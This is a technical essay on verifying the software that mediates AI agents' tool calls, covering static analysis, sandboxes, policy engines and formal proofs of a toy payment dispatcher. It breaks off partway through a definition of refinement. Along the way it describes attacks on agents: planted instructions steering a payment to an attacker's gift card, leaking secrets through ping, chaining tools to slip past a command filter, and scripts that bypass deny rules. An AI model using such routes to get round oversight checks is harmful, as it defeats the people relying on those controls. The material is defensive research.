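# Verifying the software that stands between an AI and the world: static analysis and formal proof

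## Software between an AI and the world, and what it means to verify a rule about it

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it act, for example by looking up a record, editing a file or sending a payment. The model itself only turns text into more text. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes it as a trained network that takes a context, returns a completion and never acts on its own. Conventional code reads the completion and acts on it. "Mediating software" is a collective name for that code, which may be an agent framework, a tool gateway, a policy engine, a monitor or a sandbox. Much of the literature calls it a "harness" instead, which is awkward because testers already use that word for a small program that calls a library to check it.

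Engineers have long proved things about conventional code, especially where a failure could bring down a plane or a rocket, and the same methods apply to the code around an AI. Verifying a program in this sense means checking whether any input can make it break a stated rule. This is appealing for AI safety because the rule can hold whatever the AI's intentions. If the code that sends payments cannot send more than 100 dollars in total, neither a hostile AI nor a confused one can make it send more. Researchers disagree about how best to get such a guarantee and how much it is worth. Both disagreements depend on how an AI's request becomes an event in the world.

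### The path of a tool call

To refund 60 dollars, the AI in a customer-service agent only writes a short text that names a tool, `pay`, and gives it an argument, an amount of 60.

A parser reads that text first. The *Tool Calling* documentation for vLLM, a program that serves language models, lists more than twenty parsers, because models write their calls in different formats, including JSON (a common notation for structured data), tags and a line of Python. In the loosest setting, the AI writes freely and the parser extracts the calls from the raw text, so an argument may be malformed or of the wrong type. In stricter settings, the server forces the output to fit the tool's declared format as the AI generates it. Even this guarantees only a "validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

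Small decisions in the parser can matter a lot, such as whether to repair a call that was cut off. A repaired call can pass validation with part of it missing. For example, an amount of 250 cut off after two digits becomes a valid 25. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents for *Harness Engineering* and found that one of them, Pi, refuses to run any call from a message that hit the length limit.

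The parser outputs a record. In *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents inside other applications, the record holds an identifier, the tool's name, the decoded arguments, the capability the name resolves to, and some data for permission checks. The record is still only a proposal, because choosing a tool and running it are separate steps, and a check can run between them.

The dispatcher matches the name to a function and calls it. In vLLM's example, one line looks the name up in a table and passes the arguments to the function it finds. Google's Gemini CLI has a scheduler that moves each call through validating, executing, and then completed or errored. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues read, has roughly 100 lines and passes each action directly to the operating system. Across some four million lines of code, none of the eleven agents imports a general-purpose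 agent framework. Each team wrote its own loop, so a proof about one of these dispatchers does not apply to the others.

Some systems check an AI's proposed action against a policy before executing it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service benchmarks in which some tools carry out any well-formed request, including requests that the written policy forbids, so compliance depends entirely on the AI applying every relevant rule before every write. For the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Anthropic's language models, Anthropic documents six steps in a fixed order: hooks (scripts that the developer adds), deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules and a callback function. Because deny rules come before the permission mode, they hold even in the mode that bypasses most permissions. But a call that an allow rule approves never reaches the callback,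 so a spending check placed there would be silently skipped.

When a check refuses a call, the AI gets a rejection message in place of the tool's result and usually tries something else, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. In an example from *LEANGUARD* (2026), a policy engine with a verified checking procedure, an agent reads a planted instruction in a tool's output and tries to bill a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The check denies the call because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the account. The agent then asks the customer, and a corrected call goes through.

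Beneath the policy check on tool calls is the sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what a running process may access. The sandbox can block actions that the policy check misses. A deny rule on a folder stops the agent's file tools and simple shell commands from writing there, but Anthropic warns that a script the AI runs can still do so if it opens the files itself. Claude Code's sandbox restricts every process that a shell command starts, and requires network traffic to pass through a proxy that allows only approved domains. It does not cover the built-in file tools, which rely on the permission system. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands unsandboxed.

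In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) treat permissions and sandboxing separately because either can fail without the other. A well-isolated process can still delete the wrong thing inside its own workspace, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has already escaped its sandbox.

For the refund, the outside effect is a request from the payment function to a bank or card processor. The reply comes back to the AI as text, and the loop starts again. The sandbox matters here mainly because it can keep a script that the AI wrote from bypassing the dispatcher and contacting the bank directly. Any guarantee about the dispatcher assumes effect exclusivity, which means that every outside effect the AI can cause passes through the verified interface.

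### Why this code can have a specification

A specification is a formal statement of the rule that a tool or a proof is to check. People can write one for a dispatcher because its inputs are a tool name and a few typed values, and the programming language defines what each line does. Nobody knows how to write one for the behaviour of a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that if a second language model is used as the guard, a proof has nothing to establish, because there is no formal account of which actions the guard should allow after which history. The paper proposes treating the AI as an operating system treats an unknown process, as an untrusted component, with deterministic code checking its every request.

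Moon and Varshney (2026) make a stronger claim in *Containment Verification*. They say that alignment training, interpretability, the monitoring of written reasoning and adversarial control protocols depend only on properties that cannot be formally verified. This seems too strong as a claim about neural networks in general. A network is arithmetic, and Moon and Varshney cite BEAVER, which computes rigorous bounds on a language model's compliance with rules such as a required format. But we lack an exact statement of the behaviours people worry about, such as deception, and a structure inside the network on which to base a proof about them. A dispatcher has named variables and a few branches that can serve as that structure.

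The verifier then makes the weakest possible assumption about the AI, that it may return any value the action's type allows (verification languages call this havoc). If the dispatcher follows its rule for every such value, the argument doesn't depend on the AI's training or motives.

Some components on the path of a tool call are not conventional code. In the Claude Agent SDK's automatic mode, a classifier model reviews actions and allows or blocks them. It does the job of a policy engine, but a verifier has to treat it as part of the AI and assume it could allow or block any action.

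### A payment dispatcher, correct and faulty

A toy program is enough to define the remaining terms. It keeps a running total in a variable called `spent`. Amounts are non-negative whole numbers of dollars, and calls arrive one at a time.

```
spent = 0

pay(amount):                        # correct version
    if spent + amount <= 100:
        spent = spent + amount
        send(amount)
    else:
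        refuse
```

The faulty version differs in one line:

```
pay(amount):                        # faulty version
    if amount <= 100:
        spent = spent + amount
        send(amount)
    else:
        refuse
```

A constraint is a precise rule that the mediating software must never break. In this case, the specification is that `spent` is at most 100 in every state the program can reach. Stating a rule precisely is harder than it looks. The Claude Agent SDK can cap the cost of running an agent, and Anthropic describes the cap as taking effect once spending reaches the limit. By that description, the last step could push the total somewhat past the cap. The toy constraint is stricter, and the correct version of the program meets it by checking the limit before spending any money.

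The faulty version compares each payment with the limit but doesn't check the total, so it passes any test that makes a single payment. Two payments of 60 bring `spent` to 120, which breaks the constraint. This sequence is a counterexample, which is a set of concrete values or a series of steps that breaks the constraint.

The constraint is also a safety property, meaning that every violation shows up in a finite run. An auditor can show that the rule was broken using only the log up to the offending payment. By contrast, no finite log can show a violation of the requirement that every approved payment eventually goes out, because a missing payment might still go out later. Most rules about what an agent must not do are safety properties, and verification methods differ in how they handle them.

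Trying out sequences of payments can show that a dispatcher is faulty but not that it is correct, since there are infinitely many sequences. An invariant gets around this. It is a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves, and so it is true always. For the correct version the constraint itself will do:

- At the start `spent` is 0, and 0 ≤ 100.
- Suppose `spent` ≤ 100 before some call. If the program refuses the call, `spent` does not change. If it pays, the test has just established that `spent + amount` ≤ 100, and that sum is the new value of `spent`.

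By induction, the constraint holds after any number of calls, with any amounts in any order. The same argument fails at the second point for the faulty version, because when `spent` is 60, an amount of 60 passes the test and raises `spent` to 120.

### Rice's theorem and the price of each method

No tool can correctly decide, for every dispatcher and every constraint, whether the dispatcher obeys the constraint. Suppose a dispatcher first runs an arbitrary program P to the end and then pays out 101 dollars without any check. This dispatcher overspends if and only if P finishes. A tool that always decided correctly whether a dispatcher can overspend would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

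Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does when it runs rather than how its text looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Any automatic method for checking such a property must therefore give a wrong answer, or no answer, on some programs.

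The theorem applies only to methods that must work for all programs. A particular program may still be provable, and a few lines of induction were enough for the dispatcher above. Real computers also have finite memory, so an exhaustive search of their states would settle every case in principle, but most software has too many states for this to be feasible. For safety properties, the difficulty is only in showing that no violation exists. A search through all finite runs, shortest first, will eventually find a violation if there is one. Otherwise it runs forever, and we can never tell from its progress so far whether a violation remains to be found.

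Every practical method involves a trade-off. A sound analyser never misses a violation of the kind it checks, within its stated assumptions, but it raises false alarms, which are reports of violations that no execution can produce. *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) states that a sound analysis cannot also be complete, meaning free of false alarms.

Even the correct dispatcher can trigger a false alarm. Some analysers record only a lower and an upper bound for each variable, which is a simple case of abstract interpretation. After the test `spent + amount <= 100`, such an analyser can work out that `spent` and `amount` each lie between 0 and 100. It cannot record that their sum is at most 100, so it calculates that the sum may reach 200 and raises an alarm about a correct program. If the programmer instead stores the sum first (`total = spent + amount`), tests `total <= 100`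 and then sets `spent = total`, the program behaves identically, but the alarm disappears because the upper bound of 100 passes directly from `total` to `spent`.

Other tools risk missing faults in order to raise fewer alarms or run faster. According to *Towards security defect prediction with AI*, the Clang static analyser, a widely used tool for C programs, relies by default on unsound shortcuts such as unrolling loops. A tool that followed the dispatcher through only one payment would not flag the faulty version.

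A bounded search has clearer limits. It tries every sequence of calls up to some fixed length, and its result covers only those sequences. Searching up to length two is enough to find the bug in the faulty dispatcher. But if the programmer had mistakenly written `amount <= 1`, the total would first pass 100 on the 101st payment, and a search up to length 100 would find nothing.

A proof covers runs of every length, but a person or a tool has to supply the invariant. In the toy program, the constraint itself served as the invariant, which isn't always possible. Suppose the dispatcher kept a second variable, `left`, starting at 100, and on each payment tested `amount <= left`, subtracted the amount from `left` and added it to `spent`. The program is correct, but the constraint alone is no longer enough for the induction. "`spent` is at most 100" allows a state with 90 spent and 50 left, from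 which a payment of 50 would break the rule. The program never reaches that state, but proving this requires two more facts, that `spent + left` always equals 100 and that `left` is never negative. A person can easily see these facts in a program this small, but no algorithm can find the tightest invariants of every program, as *A Few Graph-Based Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, a paper on the analysis of critical software, observes.

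### Sound analysis is also proof

A sound static analyser can prove that a program is free of certain errors, so the common contrast between static analysis as bug-hunting and formal proof as establishing the absence of bugs is misleading for such tools. *Applying the Z-transform for the static analysis of floating-point numerical filters* (2007) defines a sound analyser as one whose derived facts are true in every possible execution, whatever the inputs. If it checks a program for division by zero and raises no alarm, it has proved that the program never divides by zero. As in a formal proof, the analyser looks for an invariant before each dangerous operation and checks that the invariant makes the operation safe. In the rewritten dispatcher, the invariant was the range from 0 to 100, which the analyser found unaided.

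Static analysis and formal proof therefore differ in degree, largely in which properties a user can state. An analyser comes with a fixed list of properties to check, typically the absence of run-time errors such as overflow or reading outside an array. Astrée, the example in the 2007 work, has to bound every floating-point variable in a program to show that such errors cannot occur. Standard lists don't include a rule about total payments. A user might add the rule as an assertion in the code, but if the analyser's bounds are too coarse to settle it, the user may have little option except to rewrite the program. In a proof language, the user can state nearly any rule that mathematics can express.

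That freedom moves work from the tool to whoever writes the proof, who was once always a specialist. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, states the safety of a policy as a theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. A language model then tries to prove the theorem by induction over action sequences of any length. Other approaches split the work between a person and a tool. The person writes the invariant, and an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true, checks each step.

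The methods also leave different evidence. A successful proof in Lean leaves a file that anyone can recheck with Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, so it does not matter whether a professor or an unreliable language model wrote the file. A clean run of an analyser often leaves only a report that it found nothing, and whoever relies on that report relies on the whole analyser. Analysers have faults like other programs, and *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) describes a way to look for them. An analyser could close most of this gap in evidence by printing the invariants it found in a form that a separate checker could read.

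The trusted base is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. Moon and Varshney list the trusted base of their verified framework as the written policy, the definitions that link their abstract description to the program, effect exclusivity, the parser, the small piece of code that passes the parser's output to the verified part, and the verifier and compiler of Dafny, the language they used. They do not list the AI, its prompts or its training. Security engineers use the similar phrase "trusted computing base" more broadly, for everything on which security depends, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the code that enforces it. A proof about that enforcing code removes it from the trusted base in the narrower sense, but it stays in the trusted computing base because an attacker who replaced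 it would still defeat the system's security.

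## The case for static analysis

Static analysis is attractive mainly because it requires little work from the programmer. Someone who wants a proof about a dispatcher has to state the rule, often has to find the invariant, and may have to redo part of the work whenever the code changes. An analyser runs automatically on a whole codebase, after every change if necessary. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) made this argument for programs that control machines such as aircraft. Such a program must not divide by zero, read outside an array or overflow a number, whatever its purpose. A tool can work out these conditions from the source code, so nobody has to write a formal specification.

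The same reasoning appeals to people who worry about AI agents, because the agents' tools come from tens of thousands of independent public projects. A scanner can analyze all of these tools, even though nobody will write a specification for each one.

### Intervals and the payment dispatcher

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, the theory behind many of these tools, in 1977. The analyser runs the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on the values themselves. In the simplest version, the analyser describes each variable by an interval. Each operation has an interval counterpart, whose result may include impossible values but never omits a possible one. If `x` lies in [0, 5] and `y` in [0, 10], then `x + y` lies in [0, 15]. Where two branches of the program meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that covers both. Its conclusions therefore hold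 for every real execution, which makes the method sound.

A dispatcher is a loop that takes a call, handles it and waits for the next. Suppose the code asserts the constraint that `spent` is at most 100. The analyser must find an interval that contains `spent` at the start of every pass through the loop, so it begins with [0, 0] and re-analyses the loop body until the interval stops growing.

| Passes through the loop | `spent`, faulty version | `spent`, correct version |
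|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 1 | [0, 100] | [0, 100] |
| 2 | [0, 200] | [0, 200] |
| 3 | [0, 300] | [0, 200] |
| Final result | [0, ∞) | [0, 200] |

The faulty version tests only `amount <= 100`, so each pass of the analysis adds another 100 to the upper bound on `spent`. The analyser would never finish without a step called widening, which substitutes infinity for a bound that keeps growing. The resulting invariant is too weak to show that `spent` stays at or below 100, so the analyser raises an alarm. The alarm is correct, but it comes without a counterexample, so someone still has to think of one, such as two payments of 60.

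The correct version triggers a false alarm because intervals cannot record the relation between `spent` and `amount` that its test establishes. The upper bound does at least stop growing at 200. On the third pass `spent` starts as [0, 200], but the test lowers its upper bound to 100 before the addition, so the sum again reaches at most 200.

Even the bound of 200 depends on when the analyser widens. If it widened after the first pass, the bound would jump to infinity and stay there, because the branch that refuses a payment leaves `spent` unchanged and so would carry the infinite bound into the next pass. Blanchet and colleagues' analyser can delay widening or make it stop at preset thresholds.

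A more expressive description of the variables removes the false alarm. The polyhedra domain stores linear inequalities between variables. After the test it holds `spent + amount <= 100`, and since the new value of `spent` is exactly that sum, the new value is at most 100. The interval stops growing after one pass, and the alarm disappears without any change to the program. The octagon domain, which needs less computation, stores only bounds on the sum or difference of two variables. That is enough here if the analyser handles the assignment using its stored bound on the sum instead of recomputing the sum from the two intervals.

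Tracking such relations takes a lot of computation. Blanchet and colleagues could not use octagons over all of a program's variables at once, so their tool grouped variables that occur together in the code. On one program this gave 2,600 groups of about four variables each, only 400 of which improved the result. The tool finally found an invariant for the main loop that is hard to imagine anyone writing by hand. It filled a 4.5-megabyte text file and included about 19,100 bounds on the sum of two variables, the same kind of fact that the dispatcher needs.

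### Astrée, Infer and soundiness

That tool was Astrée, whose developers began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm about it was false. They traced alarms to information the analyser had lost, changed the analyser to keep that information, and ran it again. This reduced the false alarms on 132,000 lines of C from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* later reported that Astrée analysed two fly-by-wire programs, of 70,000 and 380,000 lines, in 1 hour and 10.5 hours respectively, with no false alarms. According to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012), the developers also reached zero false alarms on a family of Airbus control programs of up to a million lines, and the company AbsInt turned Astrée into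 an industrial product.

These programs were unusually easy to analyse. They had no recursion or dynamic memory allocation, they used pointers in only one simple way, and another program had generated most of the code. Precision is harder to achieve for other programs. *Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry* (2023) describes annotations developers can add to help Astrée, but reports that finding the right ones takes intensive manual work even for people who understand the theory well. The effort matters because false alarms take so long to check by hand. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a false-alarm rate of 5% on a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of checking.

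Facebook cared more about whether its programmers would act on a report than about soundness. Its analyser, Infer, examines each change when a developer submits it for review and comments on suspect lines. When Facebook released Infer publicly, it said developers were fixing around 80% of the reported issues. The reports' timing seems to have mattered as much as their quality. In one case, developers fixed about 70% of the reports that reached them during code review and none of those sent as a list outside their normal work. By 2019 they had fixed more than 100,000 issues that Infer had reported before the code went into use. These fix rates show that the reports were worth reading, but don't measure how many faults Infer missed.

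Even researchers who aim for soundness usually make exceptions. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by Benjamin Livshits and nine colleagues, pointed out that practically every whole-program analyser deliberately ignores some features of its language, such as reflection in Java or `eval` in JavaScript, because handling them soundly would produce too many false alarms. They called such tools "soundy" and asked their makers to state which features they leave out. These omissions matter for agent software, which often looks up functions by name or loads them while it runs.

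### Following untrusted text to a dangerous call

Most analysers for agent software look for security holes and do no arithmetic. They use taint analysis, which follows values an attacker might control. The analyser works from a list of sources (where such values enter the program), sinks (operations where they could do harm) and sanitizers (functions that make them safe), and it reports every path from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a sanitizer. If `pay` pasted a customer's note into a shell command that prints a receipt, the note would be a source and the command a sink. A function that escapes special characters in the note would be a sanitizer.

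In *VIPER-MCP* (2026), Sun, Kang and colleagues scanned 39,884 public servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They used taint analysis to look for paths from each tool's parameters (the sources) to 367 library functions that run commands, open files or contact web addresses (the sinks). In bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer, they found a tool that pasted a file path into a shell command with administrator rights, so a path containing a semicolon could start a second command. After the static analysis, a language model wrote and revised prompts until an agent called the suspect tool with a harmful value and the harm occurred. The scan confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. *No Attack Required* (2026) describes AgentFuzz, a 2025 system that also used taint analysis to direct a search for prompts that trigger a flaw.

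In a test on 130 vulnerable and 130 harmless servers, VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms and missed 10 of the vulnerable ones, because it had no rules for their types of flaw, such as SQL injection. Both figures overstate how well static analysis performs. VIPER-MCP's second stage removes false alarms by running the code, and VIPER-MCP itself had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the remaining 63.

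Agent frameworks hide connections that an analyser would normally follow. A developer puts a function in a list, `tools=[...]`, and the framework lets the AI call it, but no line of the program calls it directly. In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for 143 such constructs in five frameworks and used them to restore the missing connections. In 238 of 5,399 projects, their analyser reported that text from a prompt could reach the arguments of a sensitive tool. They checked 100 reports by hand and judged 73 to be real. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but ended somewhere fairly harmless, such as a read-only database query or a restricted calculator.

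Wang and colleagues also read the code of 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not flagged, and found 9 missed risks, mostly due to custom wrappers and tools attached at run time. If such agents greatly outnumber the flagged ones, even that rate could mean AgentFlow missed as many risky agents as it caught. AgentFlow also leaves out finished products such as Claude Code. The eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues read import no general-purpose framework, so AgentFlow's rules would match little of their code.

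Taint analysis also weakens the claim that static analysis needs no specification, because somebody has to write the lists of sources, sinks and sanitizers. One list can serve thousands of programs, but *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026), a study of the analyser that VIPER-MCP uses, notes that such lists are often incomplete, outdated or too cautious. A list of sinks alone is nearly useless. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent projects and could trace only 41% of them to any source. Cui then reproduced 22 suspicious behaviours. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and existing safeguards made the other 20 harmless.

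Some attacks don't follow any path in the source code. Suppose a tool server has one tool that writes files and another that runs shell commands. The second refuses any command containing `rm`, which deletes files, but an AI can use the first to write a script containing `rm` and the second to run it. Neither function calls the other, so a conventional analyser finds no connection. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose such connections and used fixed checks to discard implausible ones. On a sample of 100 servers, they reproduced 124 of their system's 150 reports in a sandbox, including 19 of the 20 that involved chains of tools. When they ran only the last step of each of those 19 chains, the attack failed every time. Semgrep, a widely used rule-based analyser, produced 141 reports on the same servers, of which 27 were confirmed, and found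 no chains.

The system still failed to report 43 real flaws in single tools that a rival scanner found, and its own filters discarded 44 real findings. Taint analysis is a productive way to find bugs in agent software at scale, but these misses make a clean scan weak evidence that a tool server is safe.

### Types for programs that the AI writes

Some agents write short programs that combine several tools, instead of making one call at a time. A compiler can then check each program before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces TACIT, a system in which the AI writes in Scala. A capability is a value, such as a file handle, that lets whoever holds it do something. An experimental feature of Scala 3 records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function with the type `String -> String` uses none, so it cannot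 write a file or contact the network.

TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper that accepts only functions of this harmless kind. The AI can write code that counts the words in a confidential contract, and the count stays inside the wrapper. Code that sends the contract elsewhere won't compile. TACIT also forbids type casts and reflection, because they could erase the record of capabilities.

The experiment included 131 trials with each of two language models, some with instructions planted in files and some with users who asked for secrets outright. No secret leaked when the wrapper was in use. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Writing Scala instead of making ordinary tool calls did not seem to hinder the models much. Scores rose by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark and fell from 43.3% to 41.7% on a set of programming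 tasks.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran a harsher test of a similar system, ELBA, which uses Haskell. Whenever part of the agent read a planted instruction, they deleted its real task and left only the attacker's text, which comes close to the verifier's assumption that the AI may do anything. All 735 attacks failed against each of four language models. With the policy switched off, 114–310 of them succeeded, depending on the model. The policy also blocked legitimate work, and the number of tasks completed under attack fell from 494–558 to 294–351. ELBA relied in this test on a library that checks some information flows while the program runs, so the result isn't due to types alone.

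Information can also leak through a choice. Suppose an AI's program pays one dollar if a secret answer is yes and two dollars if it is no. Both amounts are constants, yet anyone who sees the payment learns the secret. The checker in *SPA* (2026) catches this by giving every step *s* of a plan the label

λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

Here the x's are the step's inputs, and ⊔ combines labels so that the result keeps every restriction on any of them. The term pc is the label of the data that decided whether the step would run. In the example pc is secret, so the payment counts as secret too, and the checker rejects it if outsiders could see it.

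Capability types would help with effect exclusivity in the payment dispatcher. If `pay` is the only capability that an AI's program receives, no program that compiles can reach the bank by another route. The types don't limit the total paid, which still depends on the test inside `pay`. Odersky and colleagues also warn that the guarantee does not cover external commands that the program starts, or leaks through timing.

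### Code that does not exist yet, and rules on nobody's list

A common objection is that much of what an agent will do isn't in its source code. A Python program can pick a function using a string computed at run time, a plugin may be added after the scan, and a shell command doesn't exist until the AI writes it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tracks information flow at run time for this reason. *Exposed by Design* (2026) adds that source code can't show how a tool server is configured or whether the running server enforces its access rules.

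Shell commands are particularly hard to judge from their text. Zhou and colleagues recount that in March 2026 a fault in Claude Code made it check only the first of several chained commands against its list of forbidden ones. Even a single command that looks harmless can be dangerous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that used `ping`, which Claude Code ran without asking the user, to leak secrets in the name of the server it looked up. Such cases are one reason other researchers prefer to trace what a command does as it runs.

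Defenders of static analysis can reply that nobody has to predict what the AI will write, because TACIT and ELBA check each program after the AI has written it and before it runs. The programs are written in a narrower language without the features that defeat analysis. If an ELBA program calls an AI that writes more code, the new code has to pass the same check. The drawback is that developers must put their tools behind typed interfaces, which took Odersky and colleagues a few hundred lines for each of two customer-service domains.

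The objection is also much weaker against a small dispatcher than against a whole agent. The AI's output reaches the dispatcher as data (a tool name and some arguments), and the interval analysis above already allowed for every possible amount. If the developer fixes the table of tools in advance and avoids dynamic features, there is no unknown code to predict.

A second objection is that no analyser comes with a check for a company's spending cap. The usual answer is to add an annotation. For a version of the dispatcher in C, one Astrée directive stating `spent <= 100` would be enough, given an abstract domain precise enough to prove it. That directive is a specification, but it is very easy to write. Rules that depend on records and history are harder. Intervals and octagons cannot express "Refund only to a card on the customer's account", because it is not a fact about sums and differences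 of numbers. Some new analysers have built-in checks that are closer to what agents need. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents one that looks for loops in which an agent could repeat a costly action without any effective limit. It checks that a limit exists, but not that the total never passes 100.

The analyser itself may also be faulty. In 2015 Jacques-Henri Jourdan and colleagues addressed this problem for Verasco, an analyser for C based on abstract interpretation, by proving its soundness in the Coq proof assistant, so users don't have to take its algorithms on trust. However, Verasco does not handle recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and nothing comparable seems to exist for Python, the language of many agent frameworks.

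### Language models as auditors

Language models can also look for faults in source code without a fixed list of patterns. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) studies how well they do this. The Rust compiler rules out memory errors in any program that avoids code marked `unsafe`. However, many Rust packages are wrappers around C libraries, and their developers have to express the C code's rules in Rust's types by hand. In one wrapper for the SSH network protocol, a function returned text stored in memory that the next call to the same function freed. The compiler accepted a program that then read the freed memory.

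Language models audited 19 widely used packages and found 269 defects. Of these, 213 allowed undefined behaviour, meaning that the program could do anything, including corrupting memory. Another 33 were gaps in the stated conditions for using an unsafe function, and 23 were cases where the package behaved differently from the original library. The auditor supplied a program that demonstrated the fault for all but nine of the defects, and independent agents reran these programs. Momeu and Sen had reported 78 defects to the maintainers, who had fixed 24. The median audit cost less than 50 dollars.

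These results are also a reason for caution about typed interfaces for agents. The library that connects TACIT to files and networks is the same sort of wrapper, and its safety depends on whether programmers expressed the rules correctly. The reusable part is about 1,000 lines, which is at least small enough to inspect closely.

In a controlled study on one package, repeated audits produced 838 findings, and a language model judge rated only one false. A second language model rescored a random sample, and agents reran the demonstrations in that sample. AgentFlow and the system that Zha and colleagues built were much less precise, while VIPER-MCP, which confirms every finding with a working exploit, raised no false alarms in its test. The comparison is loose because the judge did not have to reproduce each fault. Coverage was much less impressive. Of the 51 distinct defects the audits found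 that were not already public, 15 turned up in only one audit. Since nobody has a complete list of the package's defects, we can't tell what share the audits missed. The auditors also looked for incomplete conditions on unsafe functions only when the prompt asked them to.

Other experiments have gone badly. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested open models on a local server and reported many false alarms and a "disastrously low accuracy". The models' openness is probably not the reason, because with full guidance DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the open model that Momeu and Sen tested, found about as many new defects as Claude Opus 5.5, at a quarter of the cost per defect. Momeu and Sen's auditors could also write and run programs to test a suspicion, which may explain more of the difference.

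Anyone can check a program that demonstrates a fault, just as they can check a proof in Lean, without trusting whoever wrote it. An AI auditor could demonstrate the fault in the faulty dispatcher by producing two payments of 60. If it found nothing wrong with the correct dispatcher, it would have no comparable evidence, whereas a sound analyser that raises no alarm has established an invariant.

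## The case for proving the mediating program

The induction for the correct payment dispatcher comes down to one line. Assume that 0 ≤ `spent` ≤ 100 before a call, and let `amount` be any non-negative number. If the guard passes, then

0 ≤ `spent` ≤ `spent + amount` ≤ 100,

and `spent + amount` is the new total.

The words "any non-negative number" are the only part of this argument that refers to the AI. Some researchers want to prove a whole agent framework in the same way, treating the AI as able to choose any action at any time. Moon and Varshney, who gave the fullest statement of this view in May 2026, call the approach containment verification. They compare it to older fail-safes, such as the control rods that drop into a nuclear reactor under gravity when active control is lost, whatever has gone wrong in the rest of the plant.

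### Havoc

*Soft Contract Verification* (2013) analyses programs that call functions whose code is unknown. It represents each such function with a routine named `havoc`, which uses the value it receives in every way it can to find errors. Moon and Varshney apply this long-standing technique to AI by treating the AI as the unknown function.

Several other groups now make the same assumption. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), some systems that check models of agents treat the language model as a non-deterministic oracle, a source that could give any answer. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's long-term memory from tampering, proves theorems in Lean that hold for arbitrary agent strategies. *Bounded Loops* (2026), on limiting what agents spend, points out that a contract between software components normally puts obligations on both sides, but can't oblige an agent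 about which we assume nothing. The contract therefore has to be a condition on the result, checked by a party the agent cannot reach.

Havoc covers only the values that the action's type allows. If `amount` could be negative, a payment of −50 would pass the guard and lower `spent` to −50, and a payment of 150 would then pass too. The proof assumes that `amount` is non-negative, so the parser has to reject negative amounts before they reach the dispatcher.

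The assumption also limits what anyone can prove. Even if a customer-service agent always refunds the right person, no one can prove this under havoc unless the dispatcher checks the recipient.

### Two machines and a relation between them

Moon and Varshney describe the mediating software as a labelled transition system, which has a set of states, a start state, a set of actions the AI can choose, a set of boundary events (the effects the software sends into the world), and a list of allowed steps. In each step, an action *a* taken in state *s* produces an event *e* and leads to a next state *s′*. Every combination of state and action must have at least one step, so the software must respond to every request, even if only by refusing.

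For the dispatcher, the state is the value of `spent`, and an action is a request to pay some amount *n*. The event is either "sent *n*" or "nothing".

The boundary policy is a predicate Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*), a condition that each step either meets or breaks. A suitable policy for the dispatcher is that whenever the event is "sent *n*", *s′* = *s* + *n* and *s′* ≤ 100. Requiring only that `spent` never exceed 100 would not be enough, because a dispatcher could send 500 dollars without adding them to the total. Including the event in the policy rules this out. Moon and Varshney stress that their theorem constrains what the software emits as well as what it records.

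The method uses two such systems with the same actions. One is an abstract model short enough for a person to read, and the other describes the actual program in more detail. Suppose the abstract model stores `spent`, as before, while the program stores only the money remaining, in a variable `left` that starts at 100, and pays *n* if *n* ≤ `left`. To connect the two, the verifier needs one relation between their states, here `spent + left = 100`, and another between their events, here that both send the same amount or both send nothing.

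Refinement then requires three conditions:

- **Initial match.** The two start states are related. In the example, 0 + 100 = 100.
- **Step simulation.** If two states are related and the program takes a step, the abstract model can take a step on the same action that produces a related event and ends in a related state. When *n* ≤ `left`, the program pays and `left` falls by *n*. Since `spent + left` is 100, `spent + n` is at most 100, so the abstract model pays too and the sum is still 100. When *n* > `left`, both refuse.
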